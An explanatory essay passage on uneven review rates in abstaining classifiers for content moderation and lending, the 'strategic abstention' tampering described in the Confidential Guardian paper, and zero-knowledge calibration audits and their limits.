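With ordinary training, Surana's classifier had an error rate of 5.35%, which fell to 0.75% when it abstained on the least confident 30% of comments. The benefit was uneven across groups: the error rate for comments that mention white people was 19.9 percentage points higher than for comments that mention no identity before abstention, and still 11.4 points higher afterwards. For comments that mention women, the gap shrank from 3.6 points to 0.1. The test set contained only 276 comments that mention white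 people, so the gap for that group is a rough estimate.

Group DRO also raised the share of harmless comments mentioning white people that scored above 0.9 for toxicity, from 0.5% to 9.3%. A review band would make this problem worse, because a platform with an upper threshold of 0.80 would remove all of those comments without review. Giving each group its own threshold hardly helped the ordinary classifier. The gap for comments about white people fell by only 0.2 points, and the gap for comments about Muslims grew by 1.9.

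### Unequal waiting

In the 1,000-comment example, 65% of the abusive comments about the religion go to review, compared with 29% of the others. The review rate matters as much as the error rate to a user whose harmless post the platform holds back.

In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) examine this problem under UK law, with consumer credit as one of their cases. Lenders often have less complete records for people from groups they used to exclude, so a model's predictions about them are less certain. A single uncertainty threshold then sends a larger share of these applicants to manual review, where they wait longer and depend more on the individual loan officer. The researchers argue that the Equality Act 2010 recognises this as a disadvantage, even though the threshold is the same for everyone. They favour showing the officer every prediction, with a warning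 on the uncertain ones, but they don't know whether that would improve decisions.

Review rates don't always differ much between groups. In an educational system that predicts pupils' answers, *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) found abstention rates of 19–22% for every recorded gender category. Rates differed more by age, from 15–18% in the younger year groups to 22–29% in the older ones.

An operator could make the classifier abstain equally often for every group, and *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) cites algorithms that do this. But equal rates can hurt the group they are meant to protect. If the operator halved the review rate for the abusive comments about the religion, reviewers would correct about 17 of the classifier's mistakes instead of 35. *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts* (2021) instead balances the error rates of the whole system, including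 reviewers, or minimises the error rate of the worst-off group. Either aim suits moderation better than equal review rates when a wrong decision does more harm than a delay. If the platform holds posts back during review, the operator also has to account for the waiting time.

### Uncertainty as a pretext

A high review rate for one group doesn't prove bad intent, because an honest classifier may also send that group to review more often. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest operator could exploit this. A hypothetical lender wants to avoid certain applicants, but openly refusing them might attract a regulator's attention. So the lender lowers its model's confidence for those applicants, calls them "uncertain" and puts them through a convoluted review with demanding requirements. Some give up, and the number of refusals stays low. The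 model still predicts correctly who would repay, so the lender loses no useful information and auditors who check its accuracy find nothing wrong. Rabanser and Papernot call this practice "strategic abstention".

The *Confidential Guardian* paper proves that such a model can always exist. Given any feed-forward network, in which signals pass from input to output without loops, and a chosen range for each of some input features, such as age and credit score, one can construct a second network that shifts the outputs by chosen amounts for people within those ranges and gives the same outputs as the first for everyone else. If a lender ran the second network on every application, a check that it had done the calculations correctly would not expose the manipulation.

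The researchers also trained altered networks and compared them with the originals. Calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into ranges by confidence, finds the gap in each range and weights it by the number of predictions there. The last column gives the gap in the range to which the operator had moved the targeted cases:

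| Task | Targeted cases | Accuracy, before and after | Calibration error, before and after | Gap in the affected range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | Under 35, credit score below 600, home improvement loan (2.2%) | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.009, 0.029 | 0.114 |
| Income above $50,000 | Married, in professional jobs (8.4%) | 85.0%, 84.9% | 0.011, 0.023 | 0.092 |
| Age from a photograph | White men (22.9%) | 56.9%, 57.0% | 0.067, 0.173 | 0.329 |
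| Type of object in a photograph | Willow trees (1.0%) | 84.0%, 83.9% | 0.066, 0.182 | 0.585 |

Accuracy for the targeted cases hardly changed either. For the loan applicants, it was 93.6% before and 93.7% after.

### Auditing the confidence scores

Lowering a model's confidence without lowering its accuracy creates a gap that an auditor can measure. If the model is right about 94% of a group of applicants but its average confidence is 60%, it is underconfident by 34 points. However, the lender may refuse to hand over its model, and an auditor who accepts the lender's own list of scores has to trust that they are real.

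Rabanser and colleagues address both problems with zero-knowledge proofs. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic procedure that convinces someone that a statement about hidden information is true without revealing anything else about that information. The audit has five steps:

1. The auditor chooses a reference dataset with known correct answers and announces a tolerance, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy it will accept.
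2. The lender commits to its model. A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope: the lender can't change the contents afterwards, and the auditor can't read them.
3. The model scores every case in the dataset, and the lender proves that each score came from the committed model.
4. The protocol sorts the cases into ranges by confidence and adds up the confidence scores and correct answers in each range, without revealing them.
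5. The lender proves whether the gap in every range is within the tolerance. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

Checking each range separately makes the alterations easier to detect. The researchers suggest that an auditor might tolerate an overall calibration error of 0.01 to 0.03, since no real model is perfectly calibrated. At 0.03, the altered loan and income models would both pass, because the targeted cases are too few to raise the average much. In the affected ranges, however, the gaps are 0.114 and 0.092.

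An operator can make detection harder by lowering confidence less. In the loan test, the mildest setting shrank the gap in the affected range from 0.114 to 0.042. But it also raised the overlap between the confidence scores of targeted and other applicants from 12% to 49%, so a threshold that caught the targeted applicants would also catch many others.

The time and communication needed for the proof depend heavily on the model. On a laptop running both the lender's and the auditor's sides, the proof took 0.42 seconds and 2.8 megabytes of communication per loan applicant, or about an hour and 25 gigabytes for the 9,000 applicants in the reference dataset. The researchers estimate that the network that predicts age would need 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes per photograph, or 18 days and six terabytes for its 4,741 reference photographs. They suggest spreading the work over several machines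 or using fewer photographs.

### What the audit can miss

The reference dataset has to include the people the operator targeted. As Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the targeted cases, detection became less reliable. With none left, the models still looked slightly underconfident, probably because lowering confidence for one group also affects similar cases nearby. An auditor who doesn't know whom the operator might target therefore needs a dataset with enough cases from many groups.

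*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that a decision-maker sees the true outcome only for the people it accepts. In lending, nobody knows whether an applicant who gave up during the review would have repaid the loan, so the audit may have no correct answers for the cases most relevant to it.

A model can also fail the test without any tampering. The two original photograph models had calibration errors of 0.066 and 0.067 even after the researchers had corrected their calibration, so they would fail an overall tolerance of 0.03. Surana's ordinary toxicity classifier had an error of 0.013 overall but 0.144 on comments that mention Jewish people. That group had 83 comments, and chance inflates the measure in small groups, but an auditor who applied the same tolerance to each group would still have flagged a model that nobody had tampered with.

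The direction of the gap is a clue to tampering. The lender's tampering makes a model underconfident, whereas Surana's classifier was overconfident about comments that mention an identity. Since models trained honestly can also be underconfident, Rabanser and colleagues treat a failed test as a reason to investigate. A proof that the operator trained its model honestly would be stronger evidence, but current methods can produce one only for simple models.

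The audit covers only the model the lender committed to. A lender could commit to a model that passes the audit and use another for real applicants, unless it also had to prove that each real decision came from the committed model. At 0.42 seconds per proof, one laptop could produce these proofs for 100,000 decisions a day in under 12 hours. At 333 seconds per proof, the same workload would take about 385 laptops running around the clock.

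### From lending to moderation

The same basic threat applies to moderation. A platform could lower its classifier's confidence on posts that criticise a large advertiser, hold them for review and still report the same accuracy, so the accuracy indicators that EU law requires would not reveal it. If the platform leaves posts up while they await review, it could use the same method to keep a favoured politician's rule-breaking posts online.

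Nobody appears to have tested the attack or the audit on a content classifier. The mathematical construction needs limits on input features, such as an age range, and criticism of a company has no such limits. The willow tree test suggests that this isn't a serious obstacle, because the researchers selected the trees by example rather than by a rule about pixels. However, they did not measure the computing resources the proofs would need for a language model.

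Reference data is easier to get in content moderation than in lending, because a panel can label any post, including one the platform never published. But if the panel splits evenly over an insulting review of the advertiser's products, the classifier's low confidence is reasonable, and an operator could claim that all such criticism is equally hard to classify.

An auditor could test that claim with pairs of posts that make the same complaint, one about the advertiser and one about a company that doesn't advertise. If the classifier were right about both but consistently less confident about the first, the operator would have to explain why. Pairs would also cover the advertiser better than a random reference set, which would contain few posts about any one company.

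An easier check is to compare the scores with reviewers' decisions. Suppose 40 posts a day on the imaginary platform criticise the advertiser and score around 0.5. If reviewers read all 1,200 from one month and found that only 24 broke a rule, the scores would be far too high for that topic. An auditor would need the results by topic, because 40 posts a day would barely change the average for a band of 1,500.

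This check fails if reviewers never read the posts. An operator who wants to delay posts can send them to review by keyword, or put them in a queue with no staff, without changing any of the classifier's scores. Such a platform would pass a calibration audit, so an auditor would also have to compare how long posts on different topics wait for a decision.
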